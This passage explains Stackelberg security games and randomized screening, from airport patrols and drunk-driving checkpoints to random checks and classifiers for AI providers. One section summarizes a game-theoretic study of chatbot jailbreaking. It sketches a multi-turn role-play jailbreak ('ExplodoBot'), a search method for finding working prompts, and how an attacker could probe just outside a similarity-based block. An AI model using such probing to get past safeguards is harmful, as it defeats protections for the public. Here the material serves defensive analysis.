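A *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* assumes that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, and a weak one assumes that the follower does what is worst for the leader. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues use the strong version in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, partly because it always exists. They also note that the leader can often get the response it wants by changing its probabilities very slightly. If the defender guards target 1 with probability 0.599, the attacker strictly prefers target 1, and the defender gets 0.391.

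That reasoning assumes that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs exactly. Suppose an unguarded target 1 is worth 4.8 to the attacker instead of 5. At 0.599, the attacker prefers target 2, and the defender gets about 0.2. At 0.59, the attacker still prefers target 1, and the defender gets 0.31. Choosing 0.59 over 0.599 therefore lowers the defender's payoff by 0.08 if the true value is 5 and raises it by about 0.11 if the true value is 4.8.

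Nearly every randomized commitment has this weakness. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a commitment unstable if the follower has another equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. They proved that if both sides' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has a single best commitment, which is stable if it is a fixed action and unstable if it is a mixed strategy. Zero-sum games are an exception, but random payoffs almost never produce one. A defender who randomizes should therefore stay some distance from the calculated optimum.

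### Solving larger games

The solution above found the defender's best policy among those that draw the attack to target 1, then did the same for target 2. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that this approach works for any game between one leader and one follower with finite lists of actions. For each action the follower might take, a computer solves a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The variables are the leader's probabilities, and the limits ensure that the follower has no better action. The leader then picks the best of the solutions. Computers can do this quickly even for large tables of payoffs, but nobody knows a method that is always fast for finding a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution when neither side commits.

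The problem gets harder when the leader doesn't know which type of follower it faces. Suppose half the attackers in the two-target game care only about target 2. The defender should still guard target 1 with probability 0.6, but its average payoff falls to 0.3. If more than three quarters of the attackers care only about target 2, the defender should always guard target 2. With many types, every known method requires very long calculations in the worst case.

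One way to handle attacker types is to merge them into a single attacker, each of whose actions specifies a target for every type. With 10 types and 5 targets, this attacker has 5^10 actions, or nearly 10 million. DOBSS, an algorithm that Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues published in 2008, keeps the types separate. It uses one set of probabilities for the defender and one yes-or-no variable for each pairing of type and target, which makes 50 yes-or-no variables in this example. This works because the defender's average payoff is the sum of its payoffs against each type, weighted by how common the type is.

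The defender's list of actions can also be enormous. There are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 guards at 100 targets. But Ordóñez and colleagues point out that the payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target has a guard, so the program can work with 100 coverage probabilities instead. Methods like these made it possible to schedule checkpoints at Los Angeles airport (the ARMOR system), air marshals (IRIS) and Coast Guard patrols (PROTECT).

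### What commitment adds, and what randomization adds

If the two sides in the two-target game choose at the same time, the defender still guards target 1 with probability 0.6. The attacker attacks target 1 with probability 0.25, and the defender's expected payoff is 0.25. By comparison, the defender gets −1 from committing to a fixed action and 0.4 from committing to a randomized policy. Committing to a fixed action is worse than not committing, and most of the improvement from −1 to 0.4 comes from randomizing.

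In another game that Conitzer discusses, the leader gets a payoff of 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to a fixed action, and up to 2.5 by committing to a mixture of actions.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the range of payoffs a leader can get by committing to a randomized policy is at least as good as the range of its Nash equilibrium payoffs in the same game. The main reason is that the leader could always commit to the policy it would have used in equilibrium. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, its response is then at least as good for the leader as before. In zero-sum games, optimal commitment leaves the leader's payoff unchanged.

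A defender may not know whether attackers can see its policy. In the two-target game this doesn't matter, since 0.6 is right either way. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) proved in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the same is true of a large class of games, because every optimal commitment in them is also a Nash strategy. In these games, the attacker hits one target, a guard at a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, and a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it.

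They also give an example where the condition fails. A patrol must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and only the first two are worth attacking. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 10 if the target is covered and 9 if it is not, while an attack on target 2 gives −2 if covered and −3 if not. If the defender commits to covering the first pair only half the time, the attacker is willing to choose target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. Without a visible commitment, the defender gains nothing by sending the patrol to targets that nobody will attack, so it always covers the first pair. Target 2 is then the better choice for the attacker, and the defender gets −2.

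In Korzhyk and colleagues' simulations, such exceptions were very rare when the attacker could hit only one target, but fairly common when it could hit several. A mimic with dozens of accounts can hit several targets, so an AI provider can't assume the two solutions will match.

Hart, Kremer and Perry, in *Evidence Games*, found a setting in which commitment adds nothing. Agents can hide evidence but not forge it. Every agent wants the highest reward, while the other side wants the reward to fit the agent. Suppose a provider wants each applicant's usage limit to match how far it should trust them. Sixty percent have no audit report and merit a limit of 50, 20 percent have a good report and merit 80, and 20 percent have a bad one and merit 20. Applicants with bad reports hide them. With or without commitment, the provider gives 80 to those who show a good report and 42.5, the average merited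 by the rest, to everyone else.

The provider would like to give people with bad reports only 20, but they will show the report only if they get at least as much as they would by staying silent. Committing to a policy in advance can't change that, and the best policy the provider could commit to is the one it would follow without commitment. The general result requires some further conditions, including that agents reveal everything when they have nothing to gain by hiding it.

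### Random checks on users

In evidence games, the provider doesn't have to pay to look at the evidence. Checking users does take resources, and this makes commitment valuable.

Suppose the defender checks each request with probability q before granting it, and the check always exposes a mimic. A mimic who avoids a check gains v_M, and one who gets caught gets no service and loses a penalty F. Mimics stay away if

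(1 − q)v_M − qF ≤ 0, which means q ≥ v_M/(v_M + F).

The next table applies this to the running example, where v_M is 100, under the assumption that a check reduces an honest user's payoff by 2, the same amount as a signal of size 1.

| Penalty F | Share of requests to check | Honest user's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 400 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 95% | 1.9 |

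Even the last figure is well below the 6.67 that honest users lose to the smallest separating signal. But the comparison favours random checks, because it assumes that a check that reduces an honest user's payoff by only 2 can catch every mimic. If a check catches a share d of mimics, d·q has to reach the required rate. When F is 5, a check that catches 90 percent of mimics won't deter them even if the defender checks everybody.

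When replacement accounts are cheap, F is small, and a mimic that gets caught tries again. On average it gets caught q/(1 − q) times before it succeeds, so it gives up only if F·q/(1 − q) is at least v_M. This is the same condition as before. With a check rate of 50 percent and an F of 5, a mimic expects to lose one account, worth 5, to gain 100.

Identity checks can raise F, though perhaps not for a state-backed group beyond the reach of courts. A deposit could also raise it. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders who commit to both a strategy and payments that depend on the outcome. Refunding a deposit to users who pass is one such payment. A deposit of 100 would raise F from 5 to 105 and cut the required rate from 95 percent to about 49 percent. Honest users would get their money back unless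 the check wrongly failed them.

Requiring every sender to first provide a signal of size 1 also lowers the required rate. The signal reduces a mimic's payoff by 30 whether or not the mimic is caught, so the rate falls to 70/(100 + F). For an F of 100, that is 35 percent instead of 50.

The defender has to hide the result of the random draw until the mimic has something to lose. If a screen announces that a request will go to a reviewer and lets the user withdraw it without penalty, mimics will withdraw and send another. F is then zero, so the defender has to check everyone.

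Suppose each check costs the defender 0.5, F is 900, and 20 of 1,000 potential senders are mimics. The table compares four policies to show the value of commitment.

| Policy | Mimics who apply | Defender's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | – | 0 |
| Check everyone | 0 | 490 |
| Check at random, without commitment | about 5 | about 488 |
| Commit to checking 10% | 0 | 931 |

As in the two-target game, commitment doesn't change the rate of checking, which is 10 percent of requests. The gain comes entirely from the mimics' response. Without commitment, as in Fearon's model, mimics remain just common enough to make a check worthwhile, at 0.5/99, or about 0.5 percent of applicants. Randomizing without commitment yields about 490, as does committing to check everyone. Committing to a randomized policy yields nearly twice that.

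The exact optimum is dangerous, though, because mimics are indifferent about applying at 10 percent. If all 20 apply, 18 get through and the defender loses about 850 overall. Checking 11 percent instead gives every mimic an expected loss of 10. The extra checks lower the defender's payoff by only about 5, so they are worth making.

The defender also has to keep checking year after year, even though the checks find almost nothing. A manager who sees those results may well conclude the programme is a waste and cut it. Automating the random selection, or having an outside auditor confirm the rate of checks, would make the commitment easier to believe. Separately, attackers can learn about such a policy by probing it, and they might mislead the defender who sets it.

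### Randomized classifiers

Defenders usually set a classifier's threshold based on the harm from false positives and false negatives and the share of requests that are malicious. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, by Lisý and colleagues (2014), argues that this is optimal only if no rational attacker is trying to avoid detection. An attacker who knows a fixed threshold can stay just below it. In the paper's examples from network intrusion detection, choosing at random among several thresholds forced attackers to use less effective attacks and substantially lowered the defender's expected loss.

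For example, suppose a lax threshold lets through up to 9 harmful actions and a strict one lets through only 3. The lax threshold wrongly flags 0.5 percent of honest users, and the strict one 3 percent. If the defender uses the strict threshold a little over two thirds of the time, an attack with 9 actions succeeds less than a third of the time and is worth less than 3 on average, so the mimic does better with 3 actions that always succeed. The defender gets the same protection as with the strict threshold alone, but wrongly flags only about 2.2 percent of honest users.

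This fails if the mimic can resend the larger attack until it meets the lax threshold, which would take about three tries. The defender could keep each user's draw fixed for some time, or attach a penalty to each flag. The randomness in a language model's answers usually has neither protection, so a user who gets a refusal can often ask again.

Calculating the best randomized policy is hard when requests have many features. Thirty yes-or-no features give over a billion combinations, each of which could need its own probability. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2015) first uses learning to infer what attackers want, then optimizes the defender's decisions within its operational limits. It approximates the full list of probabilities with a much more compact formula and adds the attacker's possible responses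 to the calculation a few at a time. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) shows that the equilibrium policy amounts to a random threshold on a suitable score, though finding the score takes some work. A defender can also learn the policy from feedback as requests come in, with little loss while learning.

Randomizing can also reduce what honest people spend to get accepted. In a 2020 study of strategic classification, Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg measured a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on changing their features, and showed that the most efficient rule has to be random.

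In the earlier example, scores run from 0 to 100, a true 50 qualifies, acceptance is worth 1 and each added point costs 0.1. Requiring a 60 sorted everyone correctly but made qualified people with true scores below 60 add points. Suppose instead that the chance of acceptance rises steadily from zero at a score of 45 to certainty at 55. Each added point raises that chance by at most 0.1 and costs 0.1, so nobody gains by adding points. If true scores are spread evenly and nobody adds points, this rule misjudges 2.5 percent of people. If each error counts as 1, that is an average loss of 0.025 per person, half the average cost of 0.05 for added points when a 60 is required.

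Braverman and Garg also point out that the institution has a reason to abandon such a rule. Since nobody changes their score, the institution sees everyone's true score and would prefer to accept exactly those with 50 or more. If it does, applicants start gaming their scores again. Braverman and Garg suggest that noisier information about applicants could sometimes have a similar effect without relying on the institution to keep its promise.

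For an AI provider, a gradual rule suits only low-risk services, where a few mistaken approvals do little harm.

### Tests that applicants can falsify

The evidence in Hart and colleagues' model can't be forged. Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta dropped that assumption in *Test Design Under Falsification* (2022). In their model, a designer who wants to approve only applicants who meet a standard commits to a test in advance. An applicant can secretly alter what the test measures, but doing so reduces the applicant's payoff by an amount that depends on the size of the change.

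In the best tests, the designer asks for more than the real standard and expects qualified applicants to exaggerate their results to reach it. The designer also approves some applicants who fall short, to give them less reason to falsify.

Randomizing can help the designer in the same example. Suppose the test can't measure anything above 55, so the designer can't require a 60. If it approves only people who show 55, unqualified people with true scores between 45 and 50 will all inflate their scores and get in. Someone with a 49 would give up 0.6 to do this and come out 0.4 ahead. But if the designer approves 40 percent of people who show a 49, that person does just as well without cheating. If it sets the chance of approval this way for every score from 45 to 50, it approves a quarter of this group on average instead of all of it. Qualified people still raise their scores to 55 and get in.

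For dangerous requests, the defender can have to grant far too many requests without the signal to deter mimics. A mimic in the running example gains 70 by copying a signal of size 1. To remove that incentive, the defender would have to grant 70 percent of the requests that mimics send without the signal. This would reduce the loss per mimic from 99 to 69.3, but if mimics are 2 percent of senders, the loss would still exceed the defender's gain from honest users.

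Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider tools that sometimes detect falsification. The designer can make results that show signs of tampering less valuable, which further discourages cheating. Similarly, an AI provider that finds an altered document could demand stronger evidence from the applicant instead of rejecting them outright, since the alteration might be innocent.

### Stackelberg models of chatbots

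*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) applies the Stackelberg model to *jailbreaking*, the use of specially written prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. It treats a conversation as a series of rounds. The chatbot leads by accepting, rejecting or redirecting a prompt, and the attacker reads the reply and writes the next prompt. A successful jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the chatbot −1, and any other outcome gives both 0.

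In the model, a cautious reply can cause trouble later. For example, the attacker asks the chatbot to play a character called ExplodoBot. A flat refusal would end the game, but the chatbot declines and offers a safety tip, and the attacker then asks how ExplodoBot might explain smoke.

There are too many possible prompts to map the whole game, so Han and Zhu explore it with a search method from robotics that grows a tree of prompts from a harmless starting point. Their defence, called the Purple Agent, runs this search against its own model. It stores the prompts that worked and blocks new prompts that are very close to them in meaning. The next table gives the average number of successful jailbreaks by the stronger of their two simulated attackers in 100 queries, over five runs.

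| Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.8 | 27.2 |

The defence and the attacks rely on the same kind of search, so these results may overstate the protection against attackers who work differently. The defence also follows a fixed rule, so an attacker who knows the distance limit can look for a prompt just outside it, much as an attacker who always knows which target is guarded can choose another.

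A more basic problem is that the game has no honest users who lose when the chatbot refuses. A chatbot that rejects every prompt gets 0, its best possible payoff, so it has no incentive to answer anything. Han and Zhu argue that their defence is well targeted because it blocks few prompts. But an attacker wrote all the prompts in the test, so the count can't show how often the defence would block an honest user.

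Adding honest users would change what the defence should block. With the running example's payoffs, blocking all the prompts near a known jailbreak is worthwhile only if mimics send more than 1 percent of them. The defender would need to know how many honest people ask similar questions, which it can't learn from its own search for jailbreaks. Zhu (2025) acknowledges a related limit of such models in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, writing that the classical assumptions of full rationality and perfect knowledge are increasingly untenable in cybersecurity.

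## What deployed security games have shown

Several security agencies have scheduled their guards with programs that solve a Stackelberg game, and those that reported on the results were pleased. But most of the published evidence is about the schedules, and very little shows how attackers responded. Two field experiments, one on drunk driving in India and one on illegal fish sales in Chile, give better evidence of how offenders respond, because these offenses are common enough for researchers to count.

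### Four systems and the people who use them

A group led by the computer scientist Milind Tambe at the University of Southern California developed the four best-known systems. The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR in August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS on international flights in October 2009. PROTECT started scheduling Coast Guard patrols in Boston in April 2011. PAWS plans foot patrols against poachers in wildlife reserves.

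| System | What it randomizes | Where the payoffs come from | What staff can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Places and times of road checkpoints and dog patrols | Estimates by security experts | Force or forbid a checkpoint, or edit the schedule |
| IRIS | Which flights carry air marshals | Ratings of features that flights share | Edit a flight's value, draw another schedule or reassign marshals |
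| PROTECT | Routes, activities and start times of boat patrols | Outside risk analysts | Pull a crew off patrol for other duties |
| PAWS | Routes of foot patrols | Where animals live | The whole patrol, since PAWS only suggests routes |

The payoffs are informed guesses, because nobody can ask terrorists what each target is worth to them. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes how experts estimated, for each road into the airport, how likely a checkpoint was to catch an attacker and how much damage the attacker could do by getting through. ARMOR can hold separate payoffs for different types of attacker, for example with a 20 percent chance of a well-funded terrorist and an 80 percent chance of an amateur. Even an attacker who gets caught may gain something, such as publicity.

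The air marshals had too many flights to value one at a time. A week of test data contained 2,571 flights with four payoffs each, or 10,284 numbers. Rating the features that flights share, instead of individual flights, cut this to 114. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* reports that a risk analysis firm valued each target in Boston by the economic damage, injuries and deaths an attack could cause.

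Staff sometimes override the program's schedule because they have information it lacks. Tambe, Jain and colleagues give the example in *Game Theory for Security* of police who insist on a checkpoint because the Governor is flying that day. But each override moves the schedule away from the calculated probabilities, and people tend to override in predictable ways. Before ARMOR, the airport police never put a checkpoint on the same road two days in a row, so an attacker who saw one knew that road would be clear the next day. A scheduler who redraws whenever a schedule repeats the previous day's would bring that pattern back. Jain and colleagues report that the airport's officers did not change ARMOR's schedules.

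The Coast Guard's staff had similar doubts about randomness. They noticed that PROTECT had started no patrols at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test, and asked whether something was wrong with it. If each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start at any of the 24 hours, a given hour has about an 8 percent chance of never coming up, so on average about two hours will be missing, as the staff saw.

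It is unclear how many of these systems are still running in late 2026. In June 2016, Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* reported that all of the group's applications were still in use. By then, PROTECT was running in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston, and ARMOR had moved to Armorway, a company run by Tambe's former students. An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* reported that GUARDS, a program meant to help the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) protect airports nationwide, had been tried at one undisclosed airport, with further results still to come. Both accounts rely on the developers and are about a decade old.

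### An attacker who makes mistakes

ARMOR and IRIS assume that the attacker learns the defender's probabilities and always picks the best target. PROTECT assumes an attacker who usually picks good targets but sometimes makes mistakes. Shieh and colleagues made this change because people in laboratory experiments, including some with security games, do not choose perfectly. Advice from Coast Guard headquarters and a team of mock attackers also supported the change.

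The model is called *quantal response*. It gives the probability q_i that the attacker chooses target i as

q_i = e^(λG_i) / Σ_j e^(λG_j),

where G_i is what the attacker can expect to gain from target i, given how well the defender covers it, and the sum runs over all targets. The number λ measures how reliably the attacker chooses the better target. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to perfect choice. If two targets are worth 2 and 1 to the attacker, the better one draws 62 percent of attacks at λ = 0.5, 82 percent at 1.5 and 98 percent at 4.

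In the earlier two-target game, a perfect attacker switches to target 2 once the defender guards target 1 with a probability above 0.6, and the defender's payoff drops from 0.4 to 0.2. An attacker with a λ of 1.5 changes targets gradually, so the payoff doesn't drop suddenly. The best probability against that attacker is about 0.63, which gives the defender 0.33, compared with 0.30 at 0.6. But if the attacker were perfect, guarding target 1 with probability 0.63 would yield only 0.11.

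The result therefore depends on λ, and Boston had no record of attacks from which to estimate it. The Coast Guard's experts ruled out both a random attacker and a perfect one. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with a λ of 4 concentrated on a single target, so Shieh and colleagues used a range from 0.5 to 4. They chose 1.5 because it gave the defender the highest average payoff across that range. They call the choice of λ a complex issue that needs more work.

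In simulations with Boston's payoffs, the schedule designed for λ = 1.5 beat the one designed for a perfect attacker throughout the range the experts thought plausible. Its lead grew when patrols did not go as planned. A schedule for a perfect attacker leaves several targets equally attractive, so if crews cover any of them less than planned, that target becomes the weak point. These results are a good reason to allow for mistakes, but all the simulated attackers followed the quantal response formula, so the simulations can't show whether real attackers do.

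### Grading the evidence

Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, sort the possible tests of a security system into mathematical analysis, computer simulation, laboratory studies with people, records from normal operation, trials with real staff and equipment, and expert reviews. Mathematical analysis is cheap and exact, but its results depend on its assumptions being right. Having a team try to break into a real airport requires fewer assumptions, but it is expensive, hard to repeat and can be dangerous. Since every kind of test has weaknesses, they recommend using as many kinds as possible.

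In calculations using the airport's own payoffs, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the defender an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams assigned to terminals at random, with equal probability, gave −1.47. In a similar comparison for IRIS, using made-up payoffs, equal-probability scheduling did 19 percent worse in the largest region. But these programs choose whichever schedule scores best under the assumed payoffs and attacker behaviour, so with equal resources they can't do worse in a comparison that uses the same assumptions. The size of the gap is informative only if those assumptions are roughly right.

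Taylor and colleagues tested some of those assumptions. When they made every successful attack four times as bad for the defender, the checkpoint strategy changed slightly with two checkpoints and stayed the same with one or three. In theory, most randomized commitments are unstable when an attacker is indifferent between targets. In their tests of the dog patrols, it made little difference whether such an attacker chose the target that was best for the defender, the worst one or one at random. However, they caution that some changes in the payoffs could alter the best schedule completely.

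Comparisons with earlier human-made schedules are more useful because those schedules were actually used. Before ARMOR, one checkpoint stayed on the same road all day, and the roads were used in a set order. In a simulation, an attacker who spent up to 100 days watching for patterns did better against schedules like that than against ARMOR's. The Coast Guard compared its actual patrols in Boston before and after PROTECT. Before PROTECT, crews patrolled much less on one day of the week than on the others, and on some days they visited valuable areas less often than less valuable ones. Both patterns largely disappeared afterwards. This is solid evidence that the patrols became harder to predict, but it doesn't show whether any attacker noticed.

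In the laboratory, volunteers played a game about pirates guarding treasure that stood in for an attack on an airport terminal, and their pay depended on how well they did. The researchers varied the payoffs and how much of the defence the players could see, from nothing to everything. ARMOR's method beat equal-probability scheduling in every condition, often by a wide margin. Strategies designed to exploit players' mistakes did even better against some players. Unlike the volunteers, real attackers may plan for months and care about much more than a small payment.

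Experts have been enthusiastic. A senior officer of the airport police told a congressional hearing that the airport was safer than 18 months earlier, partly because of ARMOR, and outside transport security specialists called ARMOR a key part of the airport's defences. The air marshals' evaluation of IRIS is secret, but it led them to start a pilot programme. Jain and colleagues consider continued use perhaps the most conclusive evidence in the systems' favour. Continued use is good evidence that the software was practical and saved staff time, but attacks are so rare that an agency could be just as satisfied with a system that deterred nobody.

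The Coast Guard also had a team of mock attackers assess Boston's defences as people with ties to al-Qaeda might see them. The team judged that the patrols deterred attackers better after PROTECT was introduced. It considered attackers' skills, resources and culture, which the game reduces to a few payoffs. However, Shieh and colleagues report this only as a positive trend, without figures. The team had also given boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, which may explain part of the improvement.

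Police at the airport's checkpoints found 4 drug-related offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, more than nine times as many per month. But the number of checkpoints also rose, from one a day before ARMOR to several, because the budget grew. Three checkpoints would find about three times as many offences as one even if the police placed them no better.

It is also unclear how the offences relate to terrorism. In January 2009, seven checkpoint stops turned up firearms, and Taylor and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that the police were catching potential attackers at a high rate. But most people who drive to an airport with a gun or drugs in the car are probably not planning an attack. In Boston, crews reported more illicit activity after PROTECT was introduced, with no increase in resources, but the new schedules and the new guidance started together there too.

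### Why rare attacks hide deterrence

A patrol deters an attack if somebody would have attacked without it, which nobody can observe. Researchers can estimate the effect on common crimes by comparing places or periods with and without the patrol, but terrorist attacks are usually too rare for this comparison.

Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average without a new system, and the system halves that rate. The chance of a decade without an attack then rises from 61 to 78 percent. Such a decade is about 1.3 times as likely with the system as without it, so it is very weak evidence that the system works. It would take 320 years, with 16 attacks expected without the system and 8 with it, for the difference to be about twice what chance alone typically produces.

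Pooling data from many airports would help, but attackers can move between them. Taylor and colleagues count ARMOR as a success if it drives an attacker to a different target, because it is meant to protect one airport, but this might not make the country as a whole any safer.

An experiment would face other obstacles. Taylor and colleagues argue that switching a security system on and off to test it would be impractical at best and unethical at worst. Jain and colleagues add that attackers respond to what they have observed over a long period, so alternating between methods would not show how they respond to either one. Researchers also lack access to many figures that might help, such as how many suspects other security measures catch.

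Arrest counts are a poor measure of whether a checkpoint deters crime. Arrests should fall if the checkpoint deters people, but they also fall if people learn to drive around it. A rise in arrests could mean that the police have chosen better locations or that more people are breaking the law.

### What poachers' snares can measure

Poachers strike often and leave snares behind, so rangers have many more incidents to learn from than airport police do. Because poachers attack repeatedly and have less at stake each time, An and Tambe expect them to plan each attack less carefully than terrorists do. PAWS uses records of past poaching to predict where poachers will go next, then plans patrol routes that cover those places. The routes have to suit the terrain, or rangers waste their energy on hills and ravines.

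In 2017, Shahrzad Gholami and colleagues reported a five-month test of such predictions in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area. Rangers patrolled more than 450 square kilometres, including areas where the model predicted a lot of snaring and areas where it predicted little. They found more snares and more trapped animals in the areas with high predictions. In 2020, Lily Xu and colleagues reported promising field tests at Murchison Falls in Uganda and the Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, and said they were working to bring PAWS to 800 parks through SMART, a widely used conservation program.

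This is stronger evidence than we have from the airport or the port, because the model's predictions could have been wrong. But the tests only measured whether the model could find snares. To learn whether randomized patrols reduce poaching, researchers would have to compare parks that use them with similar parks that don't, and check that the poachers hadn't simply moved. The records are also incomplete, because rangers find snares only where they look.

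An and Tambe describe a much smaller trial of a related method against crime on the Los Angeles Metro. Two teams of two officers made two-hour patrols over two days, wrote five citations and made two arrests. An and Tambe call the results good but give no figures for ordinary patrols to compare them with.

### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, report an experiment of a kind that can't be run in counterterrorism. They worked with 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Local police chiefs first ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held all their checkpoints at the best place on the best day of the week. Others moved their checkpoints at random among the three places on random days, and a control group held none. The researchers also randomized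 how often each station set up a checkpoint, from one to three evenings a week.

Across all the stations with checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 17 percent and deaths at night by 25 percent, compared with the control group. These figures cover the campaign and the 90 days after it. Most of the improvement came from the rotating checkpoints, which reduced night accidents by 35 percent and deaths by 36 percent. The fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects, and neither was statistically significant. The difference between the two methods was significant for accidents but not for deaths, which were rarer. (The paper's abstract credits the 17 and 25 percent to the rotating checkpoints alone, but its results section gives them as averages for both methods.)

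Arrest numbers can be a misleading measure of drunk driving. At the fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the campaign went on, but accidents hardly changed, so many of these drivers had probably switched roads rather than stopped drinking and driving. At the rotating checkpoints, the number caught stayed steady while accidents fell.

Sober drivers seem to have reacted too. Traffic on the checked roads fell by more than drunk drivers could explain, since they made up perhaps 2 or 3 percent of it. Some of the missing drivers may have had no licence, and others may have wanted to avoid the delay or the police. For these last drivers, the detour was a burden caused by the screening, which the study did not measure.

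Near the end, the researchers asked every station to hold one checkpoint at its second-best place. Stations with rotating checkpoints caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers there than the control stations did. Stations with fixed checkpoints caught 32 percent fewer, even though they had never checked that road before. The researchers suggest that drivers who saw a checkpoint on the main road concluded that other roads might be risky too. Only about 60 percent of the stations held this final checkpoint.

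Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to compare policies. The best campaign depended on what drivers already believed, so the experiment does not prove that police should always be unpredictable. Given what drivers in Rajasthan believed at the start, the best campaign lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that police were checking every road. If drivers had already known how intense the checks would be and how long they would last, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90 percent of the checkpoints on the most popular road. There was almost no enforcement before the experiment. Surveyors visited control stations on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on only seven of them.

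### Fish sellers in Chile

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. In 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak helped the government test ways of enforcing the ban (*Slippery Fish*, 2022). Vendors rotate among street markets in groups. Inspectors visited 83 of 106 groups, 39 on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one. They also visited some groups more often than others. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

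To see what vendors did when no inspector was around, the researchers had people pose as shoppers and try to buy hake on about 900 visits. Inspections on an unpredictable schedule cut the share of stalls selling hake in any form by 19.2 percentage points relative to markets without inspections. Predictable inspections cut it by only 6.0 points, which could have been due to chance. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

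Vendors also found ways to pass an inspection. Some kept fresh hake in a cooler behind the stall and sold it to customers who asked. Others were mimics, who simply put fresh hake on ice and said it was frozen stock from August. Many of them admitted to the mystery shoppers that it was fresh. Selling frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who claimed to be doing it.

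These tricks made enforcement look more successful than it was. Inspections without an information campaign reduced sales of fresh hake on open display by 17.8 points. When the researchers also counted hidden and frozen hake, the drop was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. A defender that measures only the behaviour it checks for can mistake better concealment for better compliance. An AI provider would make the same mistake if it counted only requests that openly mention hacking.

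Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also argue that frequent inspections work less well because vendors learn more with each visit about what inspectors overlook. The estimated drop was 16.2 points with infrequent visits and 7.0 with frequent ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. If it is right, defenders who check more often could help attackers learn how to avoid being caught.

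The campaign that told shoppers about the ban did almost as well as the inspections. On its own, it cut the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 13.3 percentage points. It made illegal fish harder to sell without having to catch anyone, which in the signaling game means it lowered v_M.

Both experiments compared predictable and unpredictable schedules that were designed to have the same number of checks. But the unpredictable schedules reached more places. In India, they covered three roads instead of one, and in Chile, changing the day often meant visiting a different market. Some of their advantage may therefore come from wider coverage. Neither experiment included a published timetable that rotated among the same places, which would have shown how much secrecy adds.

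### Guarding places and judging people

No defender in these deployments had to infer who was honest before deciding whom to serve. ARMOR chooses a road for a checkpoint, where officers can search a car and see whether it contains a gun. In Rajasthan, officers had a breathalyzer, but an AI provider rarely has a test that good. The deployments therefore support randomizing where a defender looks, but they provide little evidence about how well a defender can judge what it finds.

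Evaluations of deployed security games also provide little information about the burden on honest people. Taylor and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that no evaluation of ARMOR had effectively measured its running costs or any extra congestion or waiting for travellers. An AI provider that checked a tenth of its users at random would need to know how much those users minded and how many left.

*Threat screening games*, which Matthew Brown and colleagues introduced in 2016, come closer to the AI provider's problem. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes them as a model of airport screening in which an attacker poses as a passenger and arrives when detection is least likely, such as a busy period with many low-risk travellers. The airport knows each passenger's risk category, which the TSA sets from factors such as how often the person flies. It must divide its scanners and staff among passengers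 without causing long delays.

*Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) describes a version in which screening devices work in teams. Every passenger must go through one team, but those in a riskier category or on a more valuable flight may get a more thorough one. The original model required the airport to screen passengers in the time window in which they arrived. Later versions allowed for uncertain arrival times and for screening times that vary by passenger.

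Researchers have tested threat screening games with real airport data, according to *AI for Social Impact*. *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared its method with earlier ones in a simulator with five risk levels, five types of screening resource and three attack methods. Such tests can show that a schedule is efficient, but they don't establish that any airport has screened passengers this way. These games therefore belong with the calculations and simulations, below ARMOR and PROTECT, which at least changed what guards did.

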